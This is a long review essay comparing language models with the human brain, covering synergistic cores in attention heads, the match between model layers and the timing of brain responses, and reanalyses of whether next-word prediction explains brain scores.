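Even if a model's neurons are specialised, it has to combine their results to answer a question that involves grammar, physics and people at once. The parts of a system can duplicate one another's information, or they can jointly carry information that none of them carries alone, which is called synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, argue that in both brains and language models, parts near the input and output mostly duplicate one another's information, while parts in between mostly carry information jointly.

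### Synergy and redundancy

Suppose A and B are fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and C is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one flip learns nothing about C, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, but someone who sees both knows C exactly. The pair carries one bit of information about C, and all of it is synergy, meaning information available only from two sources together.

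Now suppose B and C are both copies of A. Together, A and B again carry one bit about C, but this time it is redundancy, meaning information available from either source alone.

Real systems mix the two. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the total into four parts:

I(A, B; C) = redundancy + unique(A) + unique(B) + synergy

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about C. I(A; C) is the redundancy plus unique(A), and I(B; C) is the redundancy plus unique(B). That gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition. A common one defines redundancy as the smaller of I(A; C) and I(B; C). This gives min(0, 0) = 0 for exclusive-or, which leaves one bit of synergy, and min(1, 1) = 1 for the copies, which leaves none.

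This minimum rule compares how much information each source provides, regardless of whether it is the same information. If A and B are separate coin flips and C records both, each source supplies a different bit, yet the rule counts one bit as redundant and therefore one as synergistic.

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, extended the method to signals that change over time. The sources are two signals at one moment, and the targets are the same two signals at the next. At each moment, information can be redundant, unique to one signal, unique to the other, or synergistic, so it can pass from one moment to the next in 4 × 4 = 16 ways.

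The studies of brains and language models use only two of the sixteen, persistent redundancy and persistent synergy. Persistent redundancy is information that each signal carries on its own, both now and at the next step. Persistent synergy is information available only from the two signals together, both now and at the next step. Mediano and colleagues illustrate persistent synergy with two bits that take new random values at every step, except that their sum stays odd if it started odd and even if it started even. Neither bit alone helps to predict the next step, but the two together provide exactly one bit of information about it.

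### The synergistic core of the human brain

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) applied this method to human fMRI recordings in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*. *Gradients of O-information highlight synergy and redundancy in physiological applications* reports that they calculated synergy and redundancy for each pair of 232 brain regions in people at rest. Redundancy was most prominent in primary sensory and motor areas, and synergy in association cortex, particularly the default mode network (active when people aren't focused on an outside task) and the frontal and parietal areas involved in executive control.

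Luppi and colleagues also found more synergy in human brains than in those of other primates. The high-synergy areas are the ones that expanded most in human evolution. They explain this as a trade-off between redundancy, which makes perception and movement robust because losing one copy of a signal does little harm, and synergy, which lets the brain integrate information.

Other measures give mixed support. *Gradients of O-information* also found that the default mode network was the least redundant and the somatosensory network highly redundant. But *Interaction Information Along Lifespan of the Resting Brain Dynamics* measured how a third region changes the information shared by two others. It found high redundancy in the default mode network and synergy mainly in structures below the cortex, such as the hippocampus and amygdala.

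The scale of measurement also matters. *Broadband synergy versus oscillatory redundancy in the visual cortex* cites electrode recordings from primary visual cortex in which synergistic interactions were better than redundant ones for decoding what the animal saw. A sensory area can therefore be redundant with other areas and still use synergy internally. The human pattern is fairly well supported for fMRI signals from whole regions, but it isn't a general rule for sensory and association cortex.

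### From attention heads to a middle peak

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat each attention head of a language model like a brain region. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model responds to 60 short prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking, and emotional or social understanding. Each response is 100 tokens long.
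2. At every token, the researchers record the norm of each head's output, which is the length of the output vector. For the vector (3, 4) it is √(9 + 16) = 5.
3. For every pair of heads, they calculate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy from the two series of norms.
4. They average each head's values over all its partners.
5. They rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtract one rank from the other. If a head is 90th from the bottom in synergy and 20th from the bottom in redundancy, its synergy-redundancy rank is 70.

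This rank, averaged by layer, was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell again towards the output. The researchers found this pattern in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also found it in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward "experts", when they analysed the experts instead of the heads.

The curves show the shape of the pattern but not its size. A ranking always puts some heads at the top, even if they differ only slightly from the rest, and the researchers then rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1.

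*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the head analysis on five models from the same three families, using school mathematics problems. The most synergistic heads were again away from the first and last layers, although the peak came early in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Several of the models were base models, so this pattern doesn't depend on later training, unlike Han and colleagues' four domains.

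The pattern depended on which components were measured, however. When Zhang and colleagues used the norms of the feed-forward outputs alone, synergy rose gradually with depth. The more distinct middle region appeared when they added the attention outputs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of standard models left out the feed-forward layers, which contain a large share of the parameters.

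Zhang and colleagues also have evidence about the middle layers that doesn't rely on synergy. They gave a model sequences with the same pattern but different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The model's internal representations of these sequences were most alike in the middle layers, where the identity of individual words was harder to recover. This supports the idea that middle layers represent abstract relations.

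A third study seems to agree but adds little, because the redundancy it reports is probably due to its small sample. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports strong redundancy among heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, an older language model. For almost every pair of BERT heads, the shared information was 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples in the study, and the highest value that 500 examples can produce. Two heads reach it whenever each gives a different output for every example, even if they are unrelated.

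### Growth during training

To find out whether the peak comes from the transformer architecture, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed saved versions of Pythia-1B from different points in its training. The earliest versions had no middle peak, and their profile across layers looked random. The peak then emerged gradually and stabilised.

This is good evidence that attention layers with random weights don't produce the pattern. But it comes from a single model with one billion parameters, and it doesn't show what the model has to learn for the peak to appear. Training changes most statistics of a network's activity, so almost any property of a trained model will be absent before training.

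The text may have changed along with the weights. If each version generated its own 100-token responses, as in the main experiment, the early versions were processing gibberish and the later ones sensible prose. Feeding every version the same passage would separate the effect of the weights from that of the text.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues predict that the human core also develops through learning. They cite *Emergence of a synergistic scaffold in the brains of human infants* (2024), an electroencephalography study that found a shift from mostly redundant to mostly synergistic activity around birth, with frontal regions leading. Synergy also varied with a programme to enhance interaction between mothers and infants, so experience appears to play some part. However, the shift happens well before a child can understand sentences, so if it is the counterpart of what happens in Pythia,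 its cause is unlikely to be specific to language.

### Efficiency and modularity

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also built two networks of heads, with connections weighted by synergy in one and by redundancy in the other. They compared the networks on two standard measures.

**Global efficiency** measures how short the routes between nodes are. It is the average of 1/d over all pairs of nodes, where d is the length of the shortest route between them. **Modularity** measures how strongly a network divides into groups, by comparing the connection strength inside groups with the strength expected from random connections. In every model, the synergy network had higher global efficiency and the redundancy network had higher modularity. Luppi and colleagues found the same in the brain.

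The synergy network may be more efficient simply because synergy values are larger than redundancy values, unless the researchers first put both on the same scale. *Transcranial ultrasound stimulation effect in the redundant and synergistic networks* describes a method in which the length of a connection is 1 divided by its strength. If three heads are all connected to each other with strength 0.5, every route has length 2 and the efficiency is 0.5. Doubling every strength to 1 raises the efficiency to 1 without changing the layout.

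Modularity doesn't have this problem, since multiplying every connection strength by the same number leaves it unchanged. But the redundancy network's modularity may still follow from the layer profile. If heads near the input are redundant mainly with one another, and so are heads near the output, the network already has two groups.

### Removing and retraining synergistic heads

If synergistic heads combine information that the model needs, disabling them should harm the model more than disabling other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had the intact model write a response, then gave the same text to a copy with some heads or experts disabled and measured how far its next-token probabilities differed from the original's. In four models, disabling the most synergistic components first changed the probabilities more than disabling components in random order.

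They also added random noise to the top 25% of synergistic heads and tested the model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell much further than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads. Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering when they removed heads from a Gemma model, leaving the first and last layers intact.

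The ranking therefore picks out heads that matter, but they may matter because of where they are in the model. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers. A stricter test would compare synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers.

A component's importance to the model is also weak evidence that it resembles part of a brain. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) scored individual heads by how closely their representations matched brain recordings. Removing the best-matching heads harmed performance far less than removing the heads that contributed most to the answer.

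Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further, updating only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran one version with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and another with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own attempts and training favours the successful ones. They ran each condition five times.

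With supervised fine-tuning, which heads were trained made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Hedges' g, the difference between the averages divided by the spread between runs, was about 1.4 compared with the random half and 5.0 compared with the redundant half. Five runs of the same model tend to give similar results, so a g of 5.0 could represent a gain of only a few percentage points.

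Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take the contrast to mean that synergy helps models generalise, because other research links reinforcement learning with generalisation and supervised fine-tuning with memorisation. They predict that stimulating the human synergistic core would make it harder for people to transfer a learned rule to a new context but leave their performance on the original task intact.

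But the reinforcement learning used the training problems from MATH, while the supervised training used a separate dataset, OpenMathInstruct-2, so the difference in data could explain the contrast. The experiment also covers only one small model that was already specialised in mathematics.

### Independent signals can look synergistic

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, stress that the theory doesn't specify which parts to compare, over what timescale, or how to define redundancy. They say the language-model study, which Rosas also worked on, used the minimum rule.

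That rule gives an awkward result for time series. If someone flips two coins once and leaves them on a table, each coin predicts its own future perfectly and carries no information about the other, so we would expect all the information to be unique. But calculating the sixteen components with Zhang and colleagues' formula gives two bits of persistent synergy and zero persistent redundancy. Eight other components are each plus or minus one bit and cancel out.

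Heads whose norms vary independently, but each in a predictable way, would therefore get a high synergy-redundancy rank without combining any information. The middle peak may show only that heads in the middle layers duplicate one another less. The ablation results would fit this reading too, because removing a head does more harm when no other head carries the same information. Since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took their method from Luppi and colleagues, the brain results could have the same explanation. Brains and language models would then still be similar in how independent their parts are, rather than in how they integrate information.

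Noise is another difficulty. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) varied only the amount of noise in a simple system whose target is the average of two correlated sources plus noise. The figures below follow from their equations and the minimum rule.

| Variance of the noise | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy |
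|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.12 bits |
| 100 | 0.10 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.03 bits |

The system goes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant even though the relationship between the sources and the target stays the same. Liardi and colleagues recommend comparing each result with results from random systems that carry the same total information. Ranking heads within one model avoids comparing raw values between models and brains, but the problem remains within a model. If norms in the middle layers are more predictable from one token to the next, those layers could look more synergistic for that reason alone. The same goes for brain regions with cleaner fMRI signals.

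### Are head norms comparable with fMRI signals?

An fMRI signal and the norm of an attention head's output are both single numbers that go up and down over time, which is all the mathematics requires, but they measure quite different things. The fMRI signal is a slow, indirect measure of a very large number of neurons. The norm is the exact length of one vector at one token. It ignores the vector's direction, so the outputs (3, 4) and (−5, 0) have the same norm but could have opposite effects on the next layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the norm is a simplification.

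A transformer also handles time differently from the brain, because it has no recurrent loops. Information passes up through all the layers while the model processes a single token. A head can affect later tokens only through the layers above it, which can attend to earlier positions, or through the token the model produces. A measure with a one-token delay therefore misses the direct route from early to late layers.

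The conditions also differ, because the people were resting and the models were answering prompts. This difference matters less because neither analysis measures information about a task. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* distinguishes information about stimuli and choices from the "intrinsic" information in activity that unfolds without a task. Both studies measure intrinsic information, which is how well present activity predicts later activity. High synergy between two heads therefore doesn't mean they jointly encode the answer to the prompt.

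### A control with data other than language

We have reason to expect synergy to peak in the middle layers of any trained network that reads and writes tokens. The early layers receive vectors that still mostly reflect the current token, so the norms of many heads may rise and fall together as the model moves from a comma to a name. The last layers all have to contribute to choosing the next token. Heads in the middle layers have neither constraint and can vary more independently. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues themselves connect the redundancy in the early and late layers with reading tokens in and turning results back into tokens.

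Brains also have an input end and an output end. On this account, the resemblance would be real but would come from a very general feature of systems that turn input into output, so it would not require language or human-written text. Riedl and Rosas cite work in which synergy increased as other neural networks learned more varied tasks or types of input, which gives this account some support.

Comparing trained and untrained networks tests whether the synergy peak in the middle layers depends on training, but not whether it depends on training on language. That would require a control transformer of the same size, trained to predict sequences that aren't language, such as DNA or weather station readings. If it has the same peak, human text isn't necessary to produce it, whereas an absent or much weaker peak would make the case for a link between language and a brain-like core considerably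 stronger. A model trained on text with the words in random order would help to show whether the peak depends on sentence structure or just on vocabulary.

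## The order of layers and the order of processing in the brain

A language model passes each token through its layers in a fixed order, and the brain processes each word over several hundred milliseconds. Some researchers hold that early layers resemble the brain's first responses to a word and deep layers resemble its later ones. This would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar representations alone, because the two systems would also produce those representations in the same order.

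### Timing the layers

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, tested this with ECoG. Nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast story of about 5,000 words. Seven of them had electrodes in the four areas of interest: the middle and anterior parts of the superior temporal gyrus, the temporal pole, and the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. The analysis finds the moment at which each layer best predicts the activity in an area:

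1. GPT-2 XL processes the transcript, and the researchers record the output of all 48 layers for every word. They take it from the position of the *previous* word, so the model has not yet seen the word in question.
2. They reduce each layer's output to 50 numbers per word.
3. For each electrode and layer, they fit a separate regression at 161 time lags, from two seconds before the word starts to two seconds after. Each regression predicts high-frequency power, which tracks how fast nearby neurons fire.
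4. They average the brain scores over an area's electrodes and note the lag at which each layer's score peaks.
5. They correlate the layer numbers with the peak lags.

In the temporal pole, layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word started and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. The main analysis covered the 1,709 words (36%) that were GPT-2 XL's top prediction, and another covered 1,808 words outside its top five. The table gives the correlation between layer number and peak lag for both analyses; the −0.24 is a rank correlation.

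| Area | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The middle superior temporal gyrus, which lies near the early auditory cortex, showed no clear order. The researchers replicated the main results with Llama 2.

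These correlations look more precise than they are. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their peaks tend to fall close together, and any gradual drift across 48 layers produces a high correlation. Goldstein and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the layer numbers, but shuffling also destroys the smoothness across layers that inflates the correlation. The drift went in the same direction in three areas, which is more convincing. A statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients also found a significant effect of layer.

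*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) also found that deeper layers match later brain responses, this time with MEG. The study compared 22 models with recordings of three people listening to 10 hours of audiobooks. Averaged over the nine main models, the correlation between layer depth and peak time was 0.99. GPT-2 XL had the lowest correlation, at 0.85. Two of the models, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, are not standard transformers, so the order does not depend on that architecture.

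### What else could produce the order

Deep layers have to prepare a prediction of the next token. As *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) explains, information about the current token fades with depth while information about the next one builds up. People hear words in sequence, so if early layers represent one word and deep layers represent the next, early layers will match earlier brain activity even if the brain has no stages that correspond to layers.

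Goldstein and colleagues considered the possibility that, in their design, early layers represent the previous word and late layers the current one. This would explain why layer 1 in the temporal pole peaked before the word began. As a control, they replaced the 46 intermediate layers with linear blends of the first and last. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than the blends. This result rules out a steady, linear shift from one word to the next, but not an uneven one, which a real model could make.

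The words the model failed to predict are more informative, because its deep layers contain less information about the word that actually comes. If the order came only from a shift between words, it should be weaker for these words. The order almost disappeared in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and weakened in the temporal pole, but hardly changed in the inferior frontal gyrus. The frontal result is the best evidence that the match involves more than a shift between words. It isn't conclusive, since the model's five guesses may all be wrong and still have the right part of speech or topic.

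In the MEG study, the model has already read the current word, so the shift would be towards the next one. Raugel and colleagues found that the order depended on several conditions:

- **Size.** In the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, the correlation rose from a non-significant 0.44 at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion.
- **Context.** For a Llama model, it rose from 0.19 with no preceding words to 0.93 with a context of 1,000 words.
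- **Direction.** It was much weaker in BERT and RoBERTa, which use the words on both sides.

They interpret these as conditions for brain-like processing, but the same conditions affect how much information a model's deep layers contain about the next word. Small models and models without context predict the next word poorly, and BERT and RoBERTa don't learn to predict it from the preceding words alone.

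Raugel and colleagues found the order for both the most predictable quarter of words (0.92) and the most surprising quarter (0.83). However, they sorted words by how predictable each word was, whereas this explanation depends on how predictable the *following* word is. They could separate the two explanations by repeating the analysis after removing from every layer whatever the following word's identity accounts for.

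A gradual build-up of context could also produce the order. Each layer can use context gathered by the layers below, and later brain responses may draw on more of the story. The match would then be real, but it would reflect a general property that many different mechanisms could share. Raugel and colleagues found no such order in untrained transformers, which also mix in context through attention. But these models hardly matched brain activity at all, and a nearly flat curve has no meaningful peak, so this result is weak evidence against the context explanation.

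Goldstein and colleagues also compared GPT-2 XL with four sets of features from traditional linguistics, for sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning. They found no reliable temporal order among the four sets (p > 0.1) and concluded that language models capture the brain's timing better. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*, links the study to a more fluid, context-driven view of how the brain integrates meaning. But with only four sets of features, a correlation has to reach 0.9 before a two-sided p-value drops to 0.1, so the comparison could easily have missed a real order.

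### Layers and brain areas in fMRI

Earlier fMRI studies matched layers to brain regions rather than to times. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In 2021, Antonello and colleagues found that earlier representations fitted auditory cortex better, while later ones better fitted areas across the temporal, parietal and prefrontal lobes. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues found that intermediate layers of BERT best predicted primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted areas such as the angular gyrus and frontal cortex.

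*Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021), the largest of the early studies, concerns a different kind of hierarchy, from words to sentences to paragraphs. It used fMRI recordings of 305 people listening to intact stories. The researchers gave GPT-2 the same text scrambled at the level of words, sentences or paragraphs. If GPT-2's activations for scrambled words still predicted activity in a brain area, they classed that area as processing words. If prediction required intact sentences, they classed it as processing sentences.

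This revealed a progression from sounds and words to sentences and paragraphs along the temporal and parietal lobes. An earlier study had found a similar progression by scrambling the stories people heard. The result supports a hierarchy in the brain, but it doesn't match that hierarchy to GPT-2's layers, because all the GPT-2 activations came from the eighth layer.

A single layer can also predict activity in different brain regions at successive times. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023), layer 7 of GPT-2 XL predicted MEG activity first in the occipital lobe (75–100 milliseconds), then in the temporal lobe (175–250), and then in the anterior temporal and frontal lobes (250–375). Language models can therefore help trace stages of processing in the brain even if their layers don't correspond to those stages.

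Yang and colleagues tested the match between layers and areas directly, using fMRI from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They held out whole recording runs for testing and found the best layer of a multilingual BERT for each of 416 brain areas. In most areas, most pairs of layers performed about equally well. The maps of best layers did not show a progression from sensory to higher areas, and they did not agree between languages.

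This result is evidence against a simple progression across layers, but it may understate real differences between them. The brain scores were very low, averaging at most 0.038 in any of the large-scale networks, and the model saw only one sentence at a time, about 15 words. The main model was also bidirectional, and models of that type showed the weaker temporal order in the MEG study. However, Yang and colleagues found no simple progression in English with GPT-2 or Mistral either, although Mistral's layers differed more.

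### Why the middle layers fit best

Middle layers often fit brain activity best almost everywhere. If each layer corresponded to its own stage of processing, early layers should fit some areas or moments best and late layers others. In Goldstein and colleagues' data, layer 22 fit the inferior frontal gyrus best, and intermediate layers outperformed the others across time lags, so an intermediate layer predicted the activity better even when a late layer reached its own peak. The layers may share most of the information that predicts brain activity, with each adding a smaller part that has its own timing.

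To check whether other layers fitted only because they resembled layer 22, the researchers subtracted from each word's vector the part that pointed in the same direction as layer 22's vector. The temporal order remained, but this subtraction removes only one of 1,600 dimensions for each word, so the rest could still contain much of the same information.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found that intermediate layers generally fitted the brain data best. They draw on Skean and colleagues, who found that middle layers also outperformed final layers on 32 language benchmarks, by up to 16%. On this view, the middle layers contain the most general information about meaning, and the final layers become specialised for the training task. This could explain why the final layers fit less well, but it gives no reason to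 expect a layer-by-layer match with the brain.

The review also describes exceptions. In OPT models, the fit peaks about three-quarters of the way up, while in LLaMA models it peaks fairly early and then declines slowly. In video models, it declines from the early layers onwards. The best depth therefore varies with the model and its training, so a given layer number has no fixed counterpart in the brain.

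Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the shape of the representations. They followed four Pythia models through training and compared them with fMRI from five people reading 1,000 sentences. They used two measures:

- **Curvature** is the average angle by which the path turns as the model moves from one token's vector to the next. A straight path has a curvature of zero.
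- **Entropy** is zero if all the vectors in a sentence lie along one direction, and grows as they spread over more directions.

In the model with one billion parameters, the layers separated into two groups during training. Layers 4 to 15 had low curvature and entropy, and the rest had higher values. The low group predicted all the language areas better. Within this group, lower curvature was associated with a better fit, even after the researchers controlled for training time and for stable differences between layers. This association was significant in four of six comparisons, but in at most one of six for each smaller model.

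The geometric separation probably does not cause the better fit, because the better fit appeared first. In temporal areas, layers 4 to 15 already had an advantage within the first 64 training steps, but the separation became clear only after about step 4,000.

Researchers also disagree about which geometric property matters. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Antonello and Cheng found the best fit in layers with *higher* intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. Yang and colleagues found that neither dimensionality nor surprisal varied across layers in the same way as brain scores. Synergy also peaks in the middle layers, but none of these studies tests whether synergy is related to the fit.

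The way researchers split data into training and test sets can reverse which layers best predict brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues measured GPT-2 XL's brain scores with shuffled and contiguous splits. For people reading short passages, early and late layers fitted best with shuffled splits, but intermediate layers fitted best with contiguous splits, which held out whole passages. The layer profiles from the two splits correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers extracted the activations. For people listening to stories, early layers fitted best with contiguous splits. Contiguous splits are the better test, and they show a middle-layer advantage for the passages but not for every dataset.

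### Do better models have a more brain-like order?

Mischler, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain*, argue that as language models improve, their order of processing becomes more like the brain's. The researchers recorded from 707 electrodes in eight patients who listened to 20 to 30 minutes of speech, and compared 12 models of about 7 billion parameters each.

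The researchers grouped the electrodes by distance from primary auditory cortex. For each group, they calculated the average layer number, weighted by how well each layer fitted. If layers 10 and 20 fit equally well and no others fit at all, the average is 15. They then correlated this average with distance, giving each model a score for how consistently the best-fitting layers were deeper at greater distances. Models with higher scores did better on reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning (r = 0.79). The relationship was significant only when models could use at least 50 tokens of context.

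*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) reports a similar trend in 14 models compared with fMRI data. But Mischler and colleagues cite evidence that better image classifiers can have a less brain-like order. If the trend is real, it may therefore be specific to language or to this type of model.

In *Open reviews* (2024), Nastase, who also worked on the ECoG timing study, finds the results compelling but considers straight-line distance a crude proxy for stages of processing, because nerve fibres can closely connect areas that are far apart. Averaging electrodes into groups may also inflate the correlations. Mischler and colleagues partly address the concern about distance by using each electrode's response time instead, which gave an even stronger relationship with performance (r = 0.89).

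Nastase also asks what makes the models different. They vary in training data and procedure as well as performance, and any of these could drive the trend. Two of the 12 are successive versions of LLaMA, so they are not fully independent cases.

Better models also reached their best fit in earlier layers (r = −0.81). Mischler and colleagues take this to mean that good models extract useful features more efficiently. So models also differ partly in how quickly the fit rises, which could affect the order score even if the sequence of computations stays the same.

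The score depends entirely on which layers fit best, so it could be sensitive to how the data are split for cross-validation. Mischler and colleagues describe their regressions as tenfold cross-validated, which leaves open whether they held out continuous stretches of speech or scattered words whose neighbours stayed in the training set. Their recordings consist of separate passages, so holding out whole passages would show whether the trend across models remains.

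## Next-word prediction and the fit to brain recordings

If learning to predict text makes a network brain-like, models that predict text better should have higher brain scores. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) reported that they do in *The neural architecture of language*, which became the most cited study of its kind. Hadidi and colleagues, including Idan Blank from the original team, reanalysed the same recordings and found that this result depended on how that team had chosen its test data.

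### Forty-three models and three sets of recordings

Schrimpf and colleagues used 43 existing models. Three were static word embeddings, such as GloVe, and two were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. The other 38 were transformers, either unidirectional like GPT-2, which uses only the preceding words, or bidirectional like BERT.

The table lists the recordings. The last column gives the brain score of GPT-2 XL, the best model overall, as a share of the noise ceiling.

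| Dataset | Method | Participants | Material | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in 168 short passages, read | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Sentences | ECoG | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read word by word | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Stories | fMRI | 5 | 8 stories of about five minutes, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

For each layer of a model, the researchers fitted a regression on 80% of the samples and tested it on the other 20%. They did this five times, with different test samples each time. They reported the result for the best layer and looked only at the language network. To estimate the noise ceiling, they measured how well other participants' recordings predicted one person's, then extrapolated to an infinite number of other participants.

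Scores near 100% were striking because earlier models had typically reached 30% to 50% at most. But the ceilings are low, at about 10% of the variance in a voxel's activity for the passages (0.32²) and about 3% at an electrode for the sentences (0.17²).

To measure next-word prediction, the researchers froze each model, trained a linear map from its last layer to the next word of Wikipedia articles, and calculated the perplexity, e^L, where L is the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Models with lower perplexity had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the three datasets. The correlation was significant for the passages and the stories but not for the sentences. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or follows from another,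 showed no such relationship with brain scores.

Models with higher brain scores were also better at predicting how long 179 people took to read each word of a set of stories (r = 0.65). Models that predicted the brain recordings in one dataset well tended to do so in the others, with a correlation of 0.50 between passages and sentences and 0.63 between passages and stories. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that their results weren't a quirk of any single dataset.

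They also tested every model with its initial random weights. Untrained GPT-2 XL still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, which they reported as only about 20% below the trained version. A random embedding that had as many dimensions but ignored context scored below 15%, so the number of features alone does not explain the untrained model's score.

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the human language system and successful language models may both be optimised to predict upcoming words, as an efficient way of extracting meaning. They took the scores of untrained models as a sign that architecture matters too. They compared the way engineers try out architectures and keep the best ones to evolution, or more exactly to selective breeding. This process, they suggested, may have produced a structure that resembles human cortex before it learns a language. They wrote that AI research seemed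 to be "rapidly converging on architectures that might capture key aspects of language processing".

### Neighbours in the training set

Brain recordings drift. When a participant gets tired or moves in the scanner, the signal stays high or low for a while regardless of the text. Samples close in time are therefore similar, which is called autocorrelation.

Suppose someone reads two passages of three sentences each. One voxel's responses are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1 during passage A and −0.9, −1.1 and −1.0 during passage B, only because the person was more alert during A. With a shuffled split, the second sentence of A might be in the test set while the first and third stay in the training set. A model with information only about which sentences are neighbours can then predict the average of those two responses, 1.05, close to the true value of 1.2. With a contiguous split, all of passage A is in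 the test set, so the model has no neighbouring responses to average.

Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that works on this principle alone. It first appeared in an earlier version of the work by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Each sample starts as a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros everywhere else. A smoothing filter then spreads the 1 over neighbouring positions, but never beyond the same passage, sentence or story. With a simple filter, the example above gives:

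| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| A1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| A2 | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0) |
| A3 | (0, 0.25, 0.75, 0, 0, 0) |
| B1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0) |

These vectors contain no information about the words. Yet the smallest weights that exactly fit the other five sentences predict a response of 0.95 to A2. If all of passage A is in the test set, every training sentence has zeros in the first three positions, so the regression can't estimate weights for those positions and the baseline's brain score is zero.

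With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted all three datasets about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the sentence data and nearly all of it in the story data. The share was lower for the sentences, probably because ECoG signals are less autocorrelated than fMRI signals. GPT-2 XL was never significantly better than the baseline, although that test is weak for the sentences and stories. With five participants, a difference can reach significance only if it is in the same direction in all five.

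GPT-2 XL's activations tend to be alike for sentences in the same passage, even though the model has no explicit list of neighbours. The sentences share a topic, and the model also receives the earlier ones as context. Feghhi and colleagues point out that a shuffled split then lets the model predict any brain activity that persisted throughout the passage, including activity unrelated to reading. Part of the shared variance is probably linguistic, because the brain also responds to the common topic, but these recordings can't separate that part from the rest.

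Schrimpf and colleagues' checks would not have caught this problem. They found little overlap in wording between training and test samples, but neighbouring sentences can produce similar recordings without sharing words. They also got similar results with RSA, but RSA scores also rise when neighbouring sentences have similar patterns in both the brain and the model.

### Results with contiguous splits

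Hadidi and colleagues then tested 36 of the original models and several newer ones with contiguous splits. They also replaced ordinary regression with ridge regression, because a layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 activations and the passage experiments have only a few hundred sentences each. GPT-2 XL's brain scores fell but remained above zero in all three datasets.

The correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores was significant in every dataset across all 36 models, but in none without the two static embeddings. The other 34 are contextual models, meaning their representation of a word depends on the words around it. Static embeddings predict the next word poorly and also have low brain scores, so two such points can create a correlation even if the other 34 show none. With shuffled splits, by contrast, the correlation among contextual models was significant in six of twelve analyses.

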